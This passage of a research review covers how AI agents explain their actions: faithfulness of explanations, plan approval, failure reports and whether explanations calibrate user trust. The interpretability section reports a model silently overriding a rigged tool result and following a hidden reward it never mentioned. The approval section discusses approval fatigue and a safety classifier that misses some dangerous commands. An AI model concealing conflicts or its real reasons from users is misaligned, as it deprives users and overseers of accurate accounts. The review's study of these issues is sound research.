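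For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference report by hand, and human raters judged the narratives:

| Measure | Full method | Model fills in the report | Model explains the trace directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference report (0 to 1) | 0.816 | 0.061 | No report |
| Narratives at least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Narratives that covered the essentials | 94% | 48% | 73% |
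| Narratives rated good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The results are better than the score of 0.061 suggests, because the measure counts a requirement as wrong if any part of its entry is wrong, and the format is complicated to fill in at a single attempt. The direct explanations are a more informative comparison, since most developers would try them first. Raters found 73% of them reasonably complete, but 46% unfaithful to the trace.

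A language model used as a judge approved of 83% of the direct explanations overall, while people approved of 22% of the same set. The model judged faithfulness better when it could compare a narrative with the method's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful. Developers who want to check explanations automatically should evidently give the checker something structured to compare them with.

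The human ratings cover only 12 distinct questions, and a stronger model would probably explain traces better without help. Question answering is also an easy test, because its requirements are clear and it seldom involves waiting for other people or changing anything in the world. The study did not test whether the narratives helped someone who had delegated a task decide what to do next.

### Answering from a model of the design

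A trace of one purchase doesn't show a user how the assistant compares quotes in general. Ashok Goel's group at Georgia Tech has worked on such questions by giving assistants an explicit model of their own design. In these task-method-knowledge (TMK) models, a task specifies a goal for the assistant, a method breaks the task into steps, and the knowledge describes the concepts that the steps use.

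The group has built such models for SAMI, which helps online students find classmates they have something in common with, and for VERA, which lets learners build and simulate models of ecosystems. When a learner asks how the assistant works, the program retrieves the relevant part of the TMK model, and a language model turns it into an answer. The researchers tested VERA's explanations on 66 questions and described the preliminary results as promising.

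For the laptop assistant, a TMK model might contain a task called CompareQuotes, with a method that drops laptops below the specification and ranks the rest by price. Describing this method would be a good answer to "how do you compare quotes?" It would be a faithful answer to "why did you choose A on Tuesday?" only if the assistant followed the method on Tuesday, and establishing that requires a trace.

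SPARK runs the same procedures that ICEE describes, but a TMK model is separate from the software, so it can also become false. This can happen when someone changes the code and forgets to update the model, or when the assistant learns, even if nobody changes the code. If the method for CompareQuotes is to ask a language model which quote is best, the TMK model can describe that step but not how the language model decides.

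### Translating internal activity into text

The remaining option is to look inside the network. As a language model processes text, it represents its state at each point as a long list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to turn these numbers into readable text.

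The method trains two copies of the model together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to recover, so the verbaliser has a reason to include it. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

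This objective does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that another model wrote. They also run experiments to check whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean.

#### An ignored tool result

In a case very close to what an assistant's user might ask about, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A trace would show the discrepancy, but not whether the model had misread the output, distrusted it or never relied on it.

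The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that figure. They referred to deception only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result.

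#### Changing the stated reason

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a version of the faithfulness test, in which researchers change the stated reason and see whether the behaviour changes. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but put a formula rewarding even numbers in its instructions. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations.

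The researchers then edited those descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. They converted the original and edited texts back into activations and added the difference to the model's own state. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence of a cause than the hint experiments provide, because the researchers altered the supposed reason inside the model. But small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, they tried to change the rhyme the model was planning for a poem, and the edit worked about half the time.

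#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. When the text was a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser's description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

People can check those claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, so its account, too, may be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by other means.

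The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each activation, so covering every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent's log for a single purchase could easily exceed that, so someone would have to choose which moments to examine, such as the one where the agent settled on A.

Simpler tools read out individual concepts instead of whole descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present one that needs only one linear calculation per layer of the network. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

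#### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December 2026, says the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, so the team evidently does not consider them finished.

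An explanation for a user arguably needs to be more reliable than a monitor. If a monitor raises a false alarm, a person can investigate, but the laptop user cannot check a description of her assistant's activations. She may not even be able to get one, because these methods need access to the network's internals. A company that runs an open-weight model can use the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, but a customer of a closed model depends on what the provider chooses to disclose.

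## When to explain, how much, and on whose initiative

Even a faithful explanation can come too late or contain too much, and the user may never get it if she doesn't think to ask. If the assistant tells her on Monday morning that it intends to charge her research grant, before it has written to any supplier, she can still act on the information, but by Friday the order is with the purchasing department and she can only complain.

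### Before, during and after a task

In their survey *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) distinguish explanations that a system gives before, during and after a task. For an assistant, the differences are roughly these:

| When | What the user sees | What she can do | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The plan | Change or reject it before anything happens | Reading every plan, including those she would have accepted unread |
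| During | Status and reasons | Redirect the work, supply what is missing, or stop it | Interruptions, or the effort of watching |
| After | An account of what happened | Check the result, undo what she still can, and correct the assistant for next time | Piecing together work she did not see |

#### Plans to approve

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows a plan before it acts. It is an LLM agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, it first asks a question, then writes its plan as a list of steps in plain English (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025). The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. A plan written as a program would be more flexible, but fewer people could read it.

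In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. Her request was clear, so a clarifying question would probably not have revealed the problem.

*IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a topic and write a report, offers some evidence that early feedback is especially useful. For both models in its timing comparison, feedback on the plan raised the average score more than feedback only during research or only during writing. Feedback at all three stages did best overall. The comparison is rough because the stages had different budgets. It also concerns feedback rather than explanation, though users need to see a plan before they can give useful feedback on it.

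#### Status and changes of plan

A user may accept a plan and later find that it no longer suits her. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that lets scientists keep changing the plan as results come in. The plan sits inside a document, and each step is assigned to either the user or the agent. A user can run one step, correct its output, and then revise the steps that follow.

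Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat assistant in sessions of about 25 minutes. They spent 34% of the time inspecting output with Cocoa and 54% with the chat assistant. They also rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly, so the study suggests that Cocoa gives users more control but not that it improves their research.

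Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, about a third, but they had to look at a step to know whether it needed changing. Some ran the plan one step at a time so that an early mistake would not spoil later work. Others let the whole plan run and checked the early steps as it went, which saved time if nothing was wrong. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which involving users during execution improved an agent's results but demanded a lot of mental effort.

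Magentic-UI reduces this effort by showing a progress bar and collapsing the details of each finished step. The bar measures progress crudely, by counting completed steps. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, so the bar often had only one position between start and finish. In the laptop example, it would show that GetQuotes is done, but not that the approver has had the form since Tuesday.

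#### Accounts of finished work

Twelve people tested Magentic-UI for an hour each, running three tasks at once. One reviewed the code and every screenshot afterwards, while another only glanced at results as they appeared. Several checked the agent's work only when the output looked wrong, so they would miss mistakes that looked plausible. Some found it easy to return to a task because the interface had summarised it, but two had trouble working out what the agent had done while they were away.

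When a user returns from lunch, the agent's account of its work should probably start with the result and anything unresolved, and let her open the evidence behind each step. Three participants found the agent's written reasoning too long, and five disliked plans that were wordy or packed several ideas into one step.

### How much to include

CALO's users had also complained about the level of detail in its feedback. "More detail" is an ambiguous request, because an explanation can vary on at least three separate scales:

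- Abstraction is how coarsely the explanation describes objects and actions. "Ordered a laptop" is more abstract than "sent form 218 to the purchasing inbox".
- Specificity is how many of the relevant considerations it covers.
- Verbosity is how fully it describes the course of the task, from the last action alone to every action with its preconditions and effects.

Suppose the user asks, "Why did you order from A?" The assistant could change one setting at a time:

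| Abstraction | Specificity | Verbosity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | I ordered from A because it was the cheapest. |
| Low | Low | Low | I sent form 218 to the purchasing inbox with A's quote for $1,000, because B quoted $1,040 and C quoted $1,100. |
| High | High | Low | I ordered from A because it was the cheapest, can deliver by Friday and is on the company's list of suppliers. |
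| High | Low | High | I got three quotes, which I needed before asking for approval. Once the approver had signed, I could order, and I chose A because it was the cheapest. |

The last three answers all contain more detail than the first, but they suit different users. The form number doesn't help someone who wonders whether delivery time played any part. An assistant with a single "more detail" button has to guess which scale the user means. The settings also multiply each other's effect on length, because a verbose account at a low level of abstraction lists the conditions for every e-mail and form.

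#### Leaving out what the user can work out

Under Grice's conversational maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. A program can follow this maxim only if it has a way to test what the listener needs, and R. Michael Young worked on such a test in the 1990s. Young (1997) observes in *Less is more* that even the simplest plan in a planner's memory contains more detail than people normally put into a description.

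*Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions* (Young, 1996) treats a description as a partial plan, which the listener completes by searching through possible additions. The complete plans she reaches depend on her preferences and on how much reasoning she can do. A program with a model of that search can generate a short description, predict how she would complete it, and try another if she would reach the wrong plan.

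For the laptop, a candidate description might be "get three quotes, then order the cheapest". An experienced employee would infer that the approver also has to sign. A new employee might not, so the description she gets has to include that step. Neither needs to be told that the assistant will attach the quotes to the form.

Young (1999), in *Cooperative Plan Identification*, tested the resulting system by measuring how well people followed its instructions, rather than asking which descriptions they liked. People using its instructions made fewer errors and achieved a higher percentage of their goals than people whose instructions came from other methods.

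But those people were carrying out the plan themselves. A user who delegates reads the plan to check whether she objects to any of it, and she may object to a step she could easily have inferred. If the assistant always charges laptops to her research grant, under the maxim it could omit the grant from the plan, even though the grant may be nearly empty this month. An assistant that wants approval should include any step that spends money or can't be undone, even if the step is obvious.

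#### Summaries of whole plans

Cutting obvious steps still leaves a long list if the plan has 50 steps. Myers (2006), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, takes a different approach and describes the plan as a whole. Her method needs a metatheory, which is a set of labels that a developer adds to the planner's knowledge to mark what matters to people. It has three main kinds of label:

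- Task features mark types of activity, such as reconnaissance, that a plan may or may not include.
- Template features rate a way of doing a task on qualities such as speed, usually as low, medium or high.
- Roles mark what a person or object is for, such as the starting point of a journey or the force that carries out an assault.

An earlier version of the paper applies this to nine plans for a military hostage rescue. One is nearly 50 lines long and hard to follow. Its summary shows that the plan includes reconnaissance and fire support but no diversion, that it should cause little collateral damage, and that it is highly vulnerable to ground fire. The summary also shows that all the transport is by air, which is hard to spot in the full list.

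The labels also help compare plans. A second plan of similar size uses a satellite for reconnaissance where the first sends a ground team, and it includes refuelling. Myers also calculates a distance between plans, the weighted sum of their differences in task features, template features and roles. With equal weights, variants of the same basic plan were 0.08 to 0.15 apart, while these two were 0.31 apart. The distances match the differences the plans' creator built in, but this doesn't establish whether a commander would understand the plans better.

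The method rates a whole plan by averaging the ratings of its parts, which can hide a serious risk from the user who has to approve it. Low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. If a purchase has four low-risk parts and one high-risk part, the average is 0.2, which is closest to low, so the user would approve a "low-risk" plan that contains a high-risk step. For risks, an assistant should report the worst part alongside the average.

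### Who starts the explanation

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant explains itself only when the user asks. This never interrupts her, but she has to suspect that there is something to ask about. ICEE suggested follow-up questions, as current chat interfaces often do. These suggestions help a user who has already started asking, but not one who hasn't noticed that her laptop is going to the wrong office.

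Volunteering an explanation covers that case, but it interrupts the user. Mozannar and colleagues wanted Magentic-UI to interrupt as little as possible, so they instructed it to ask for help only if a task needed clarifying or its other agents had failed. They chose this wording by trying the system out, because they had no data showing when an interruption was right.

A few interruptions can be enough to improve an assistant's results. On 162 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, Magentic-UI solved 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked the user for help in only 10% of tasks. However, the user also improved the plans at the start and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where Magentic-UI had none, so only part of the gain came from the requests for help.

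#### A rule for volunteering

One of the theories that Rosenfeld and Richardson review, by Roger Schank, holds that explanations deal with anomalies, where something does not fit a person's picture of the world. An assistant can turn this into a rule:

1. Record what the user expects. Use the plan she last approved or, if there is none, how the same task went last time.
2. Compare each new step, cost and delay with that record.
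3. If something differs, check whether it affects the price, the delivery date, who sees her information, or anything she can't undo.
4. If it does, tell her what has changed, why, and what she can do about it. Otherwise, put it in the log.

The rule works well for the second signature on the March laptop purchase, which wasn't part of January's purchase and delays delivery. The assistant can explain the signature at once, so she doesn't have to discover the delay and ask about it.

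The rule prompts needless explanations when the user causes the change. Suppose she has approved an order from A, then tells the assistant to buy from B. Because B is more expensive and differs from the approved plan, the assistant stops to explain the change and asks her to confirm it. In a very similar case, three of Magentic-UI's testers found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested. The assistant can avoid this by updating its record of the user's expectations with every instruction she gives, before making the comparison.

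A harder failure is when the assistant stays silent about something she doesn't expect. If she accepted Monday's plan without reading it, the record shows that she expects the assistant to charge her grant. The assistant then charges the grant without explaining, because the charge matches the record, and she is surprised on Friday. The rule depends on good evidence of what she believes, and a click on "accept" can be weak evidence.

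Users may also want more interruptions than designers assume. Five of the 12 testers wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task was vague, for example about their budget before it recommended restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions at once rather than spread out.

### Explaining a failure

A user almost never expects a task to fail, so the assistant should normally report a failure without being asked. She then needs to know what went wrong, whether something she did caused it, and what can be done.

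Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, built a robot at Tufts University that answers the first of these from a series of checks. Each check corresponds to a type of failure, and the types carry over to office work:

| Type of failure | What the check finds | Laptop example | A likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ignorance | The robot has no script for the action | The assistant has never learned to order from an auction site | Teach it, or choose another supplier |
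| Obligation | The person lacks the authority to give the command | The user may not spend from this budget | Ask someone who may |
| Condition | Something that must be true first is false | The form has no signature | Get the signature |
| Execution | The action started but did not give the expected result | The supplier's site returned an error after the assistant pressed "order" | Find out whether the order went through |

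The robot stops at the first check that fails, so a user with two problems would fix one and only then hear about the other. An office assistant could avoid this by running the remaining checks before it reports.

Thielstrom and colleagues then compared four ways to word the explanation. The shortest gives the goal and the failed action: "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." The second replaces the failed action with the reason it failed, which is that the scale is occupied. The third adds that preparing something requires weighing it, and the fourth includes every step connecting the goal to the reason.

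A hundred people recruited online, 25 for each wording, watched four videos in which the robot failed to prepare a product. After each video, they tried to choose the right remedy from five options. People who heard the version without a reason chose correctly significantly less often than any other group. The three versions with a reason did not differ significantly, so the second, which is short, may be all a user needs to find the remedy.

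The test's design partly determines the result, because someone told only that the robot can't weigh the product has to guess whether to clear the scale or repair the robot's vision. Developers still write messages like this, such as "I couldn't complete your order."

The reason an assistant gives for a problem doesn't always show whether the user caused it. For example, the assistant may say it still needs a third quote, when the cause is that the user specified a model only two suppliers stock. It can tell her so without blaming her: "Only two suppliers stock the model you specified. If you accept a similar one, I can get a third quote."

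Execution failures need the most care. The robot can detect that it engaged its motors and that they did not respond, but not why. Similarly, an assistant that gets an error after pressing "order" may be unable to tell whether it has bought a laptop. It should say so, because a user who hears only that the order failed may order again and end up with two laptops.

### Asking for approval

Users of current agents see approval requests more often than any other kind of explanation, and each request has to be worth the interruption. In Magentic-UI, developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must ask before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never asks before one that is never irreversible, such as scrolling. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask.

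Testers wanted to approve payments and e-mails, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no, to change the plan. This is reasonable, since a user who wants the laptop from a different supplier can't say so by answering yes or no to "Approve this order?"

The best evidence on what happens when assistants make many requests comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

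Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The percentages alone don't establish this, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, while a plan gives people more to disagree with. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more convincing. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

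The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. But even the early rate is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask less often. In auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026, a classifier checks each action. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, though this doesn't show how often it blocks harmless ones. Simon Willison agrees on his weblog that constant confirmation doesn't make people safer, but points out that 11% of the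 dangerous commands still got through.

Experienced users had already been moving away from step-by-step approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. To do that in time, they need to see clearly what it is doing and be warned when it leaves the plan.

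## Whether explanations lead to well-placed trust

The usual case for building explanations into an assistant is an argument in three steps:

1. Explanations improve the user's understanding of the assistant.
2. A user who understands the assistant trusts it when it is right and distrusts it when it is wrong.
3. A user whose trust is well placed gets better results.

CALO's users expected to trust the assistant more if they could see its reasoning and sources. But an explanation can also lead to misplaced trust. A user buying a laptop might understand how her assistant compares quotes and still approve a bad order because the explanation sounded sensible.

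### Calibrated trust

de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, call trust calibrated when a person's view of a machine's trustworthiness matches how trustworthy it really is. Over-trust leads people to misuse the machine, while under-trust leads them to neglect it and do unnecessary work.

A user's trust can match the assistant's overall record without helping her much. If seven of its ten plans are right and she believes that seven are right, her trust is calibrated on average, but she still doesn't know which three to reject. She needs to trust the right plans and doubt the wrong ones.

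Suppose the assistant proposes ten purchases, of which five are right and five are wrong. The table shows what she might do with three kinds of explanation:

| Explanations | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Persuasive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Informative | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

With persuasive explanations, she accepts eight plans instead of five but makes fewer good decisions. She still accepts five when the explanations are informative, and makes two more good decisions than before. In a survey, she would probably report more trust in the assistant after the persuasive explanations.

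People's actions also may not match the trust they report. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about how to act. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They said they trusted human experts but relied on them little.

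### Explanations and what users learn

*"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a University of Illinois dissertation, describes two experiments that bear on whether explanations improve understanding. In one, 526 people used a film recommender. In the other, 529 people played a game in which three diners split the bill and each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. A program called the Dining Guru advised them what to order.

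Rodriguez varied whether the program explained its advice, how much control people had over it, and how much random error it contained. Participants took a test on films or on the game before and after using the program. Those who got explanations or more control learned less than those who had an accurate program with no explanations and little or no control. The effects were small, about half a question on tests of 8 and 11 questions, and the effect of explanations alone on the film test was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

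Rodriguez concludes that explanations and control made the programs seem competent, so people over-trusted them and stopped using their own judgement. This is plausible, but the tests measured knowledge, not trust. The explanations may instead have distracted people from the game. Recommendations can also give a skewed picture of a subject. As Rodriguez points out, a horror fan who is recommended mostly horror films may conclude that horror has the highest ratings. In an earlier version of the dining game, which presented the adviser as a tool instead of an agent, people learned equally well in every condition.

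The dissertation also suggests that a less reliable program can counteract over-trust by making people think for themselves, but the two experiments had conflicting results. Among people who got explanations, adding errors reduced the estimated loss of knowledge about films from 0.30 to 0.19, but increased the loss in the dining game from 0.46 to 0.61.

Neither test included questions about how the program worked. Someone who lets an assistant buy her laptops may learn less about laptops but more about the assistant, and these experiments could have detected only the first change.

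### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

A plan that a user reads before the assistant acts is also a kind of explanation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trust such plans when they should. The 248 participants worked with an LLM agent on six simulated everyday tasks, in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither.

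Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan that scored 5 out of 5 for quality, or distrusted one that scored less. The ranges in the table cover the four groups:

| Task | Perceived risk | Agent's plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results with no user involvement |
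|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | High | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | High | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair | High | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarms | Low | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Flights | Low | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's plans without reading them would also have scored 50%. The correlation between trust in a plan and the plan's quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

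Letting people edit the plan did not make their trust better calibrated on any task, and made it worse on the alarm task. Involving them in carrying out the plan did not significantly change whether they trusted the results appropriately, but it made the work more demanding and lowered their confidence.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. In the currency task, for example, the plan put buying euros and selling dollars in the same step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never sold the dollars. The tutorial covered this rule, but the plan looks correct to someone who has forgotten it. One participant mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

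The 50% figure probably understates how well-placed people's trust was, because it compares their trust with the quality of the plan, although the question was about the outcome. The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without user involvement, so people who trusted it were usually right. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary. When the researchers compared trust in the agent's execution with the actual results, about 65% of judgements were calibrated. But roughly half of the people who let the agent do the currency trades alone trusted the result, which was wrong every time.

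All the high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all the low-risk ones had correct plans, so the study can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Its agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. The study is still good evidence against the claim that understanding a plan leads to well-placed trust, at least if understanding means being able to read and follow the plan. Every group saw the plans, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

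### When a full explanation did worse than none

In an experiment on BDI agents, Winikoff randomly assigned people to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations (which leave out reasons that don't distinguish the action from its alternative) or no explanations. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

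At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two pancake scenarios and the full version in the third pancake scenario and the first drone scenario. They had no significant preference in the last two drone scenarios.

Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. People who got no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

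More surprisingly, in the third pancake scenario and the first drone scenario, people who received full explanations were significantly less positive that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Participants had preferred the full explanation in exactly these two scenarios, so a designer who relied only on their preferences would have chosen the explanation that did worse.

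#### Why it might have done worse

Winikoff speculates that explanations reduce trust when they are too long or complex, but his results give this limited support. In the two scenarios where full explanations reduced trust, they contained four reasons each. The full explanations in the last two drone scenarios were longer and did not reduce trust. Ratings of the level of detail also did not differ significantly between the full and contrastive explanation groups.

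Kaptein and colleagues, whom Winikoff cites, offer another account. They found that explanations made users of a long-term health-support program for children with diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations, and suggested that people may be put off by being told what they already know. This fits the pancake scenario, in which the robot explains that it flipped a pancake partly because it wants to make pancakes.

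An explanation also gives people something to disagree with. In one scenario, a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. One of its stated reasons is that it has received no new requests, which a reader could easily take to mean that it has forgotten the rescuer. Someone who gets no explanation still knows from the scene description that the battery is low, and may find that reason sufficient.

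Some of the result may be due to chance, since Winikoff tested six scenarios and the p-values for these two were about 0.01. Trust also depended partly on people's general trust in technology, which had a correlation of 0.52 with trust in the robot and 0.38 with trust in the drone.

Both systems in this experiment were trustworthy, so more trust was always better. The experiment therefore tests whether explanations raise trust, but not whether they make it well placed, because contrastive explanations might also have made people trust a mistake. It only weakly supports the claim about understanding, because people thought they understood the system better with contrastive explanations than with full ones in just one of six scenarios.

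### Explanations from language models

To test calibration, an experiment needs some wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

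There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

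One-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Written reasoning also led people to accept more right answers, but it left acceptance of wrong ones practically unchanged and tied for the best overall score. Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation persuade people without informing them. That conclusion fits the one-sided arguments reasonably well but is too harsh on the written reasoning.

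Showing people arguments for and against an answer did the most to stop them accepting wrong ones. This looks promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over showing nothing was only about seven judgements. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant could still easily use this format, for example by saying "Supplier A is the cheapest of the three, but its quote doesn't say whether delivery is included."

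The study also gives a reason to doubt people's own reports of understanding. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the written reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 had answered, and R1 had no part in them.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls it a false assumption that explanations calibrate trust, and cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. Sources may help more. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. CALO's users had asked for this kind of information. But a source helps only if someone checks it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*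 cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

#### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that searches websites and fills in forms. It reports three experiments with Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants.

The first showed how easily people miss a small error. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

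In the second experiment, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these percentages are only a rough comparison. People who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A reasonable process can still include a misread price, which a summary of the steps may leave out.

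The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions, and compared it with the existing one. People found errors faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), though with 12 people this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85), so their confidence was less well calibrated in those cases.

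One encouraging result comes from *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations from a language model. Explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. However, the volunteers were evaluating trust itself, which is an unusual task. The result is strong evidence of calibration only if some of the explanations supported wrong answers, because if nearly all of them were right, people could have improved just by agreeing with them.

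### From well-placed trust to better results

Even calibrated trust may not improve decisions. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, showing an AI's confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Palod and colleagues explain that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. If the laptop assistant reports a well-calibrated 70% confidence in each of ten plans, its user can expect about three to be wrong but cannot tell which.

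A user who suspects a mistake must also be able to fix it. In the study by He and colleagues, the agent got 54% of tasks right with no user involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and its execution, which was not a significant difference. With involvement, success rose from 0% to 13% on the currency trades and from 6% to 22% on the trip to Japan. But it fell from 95% to 82% on the alarm task because some people introduced errors into a correct plan.

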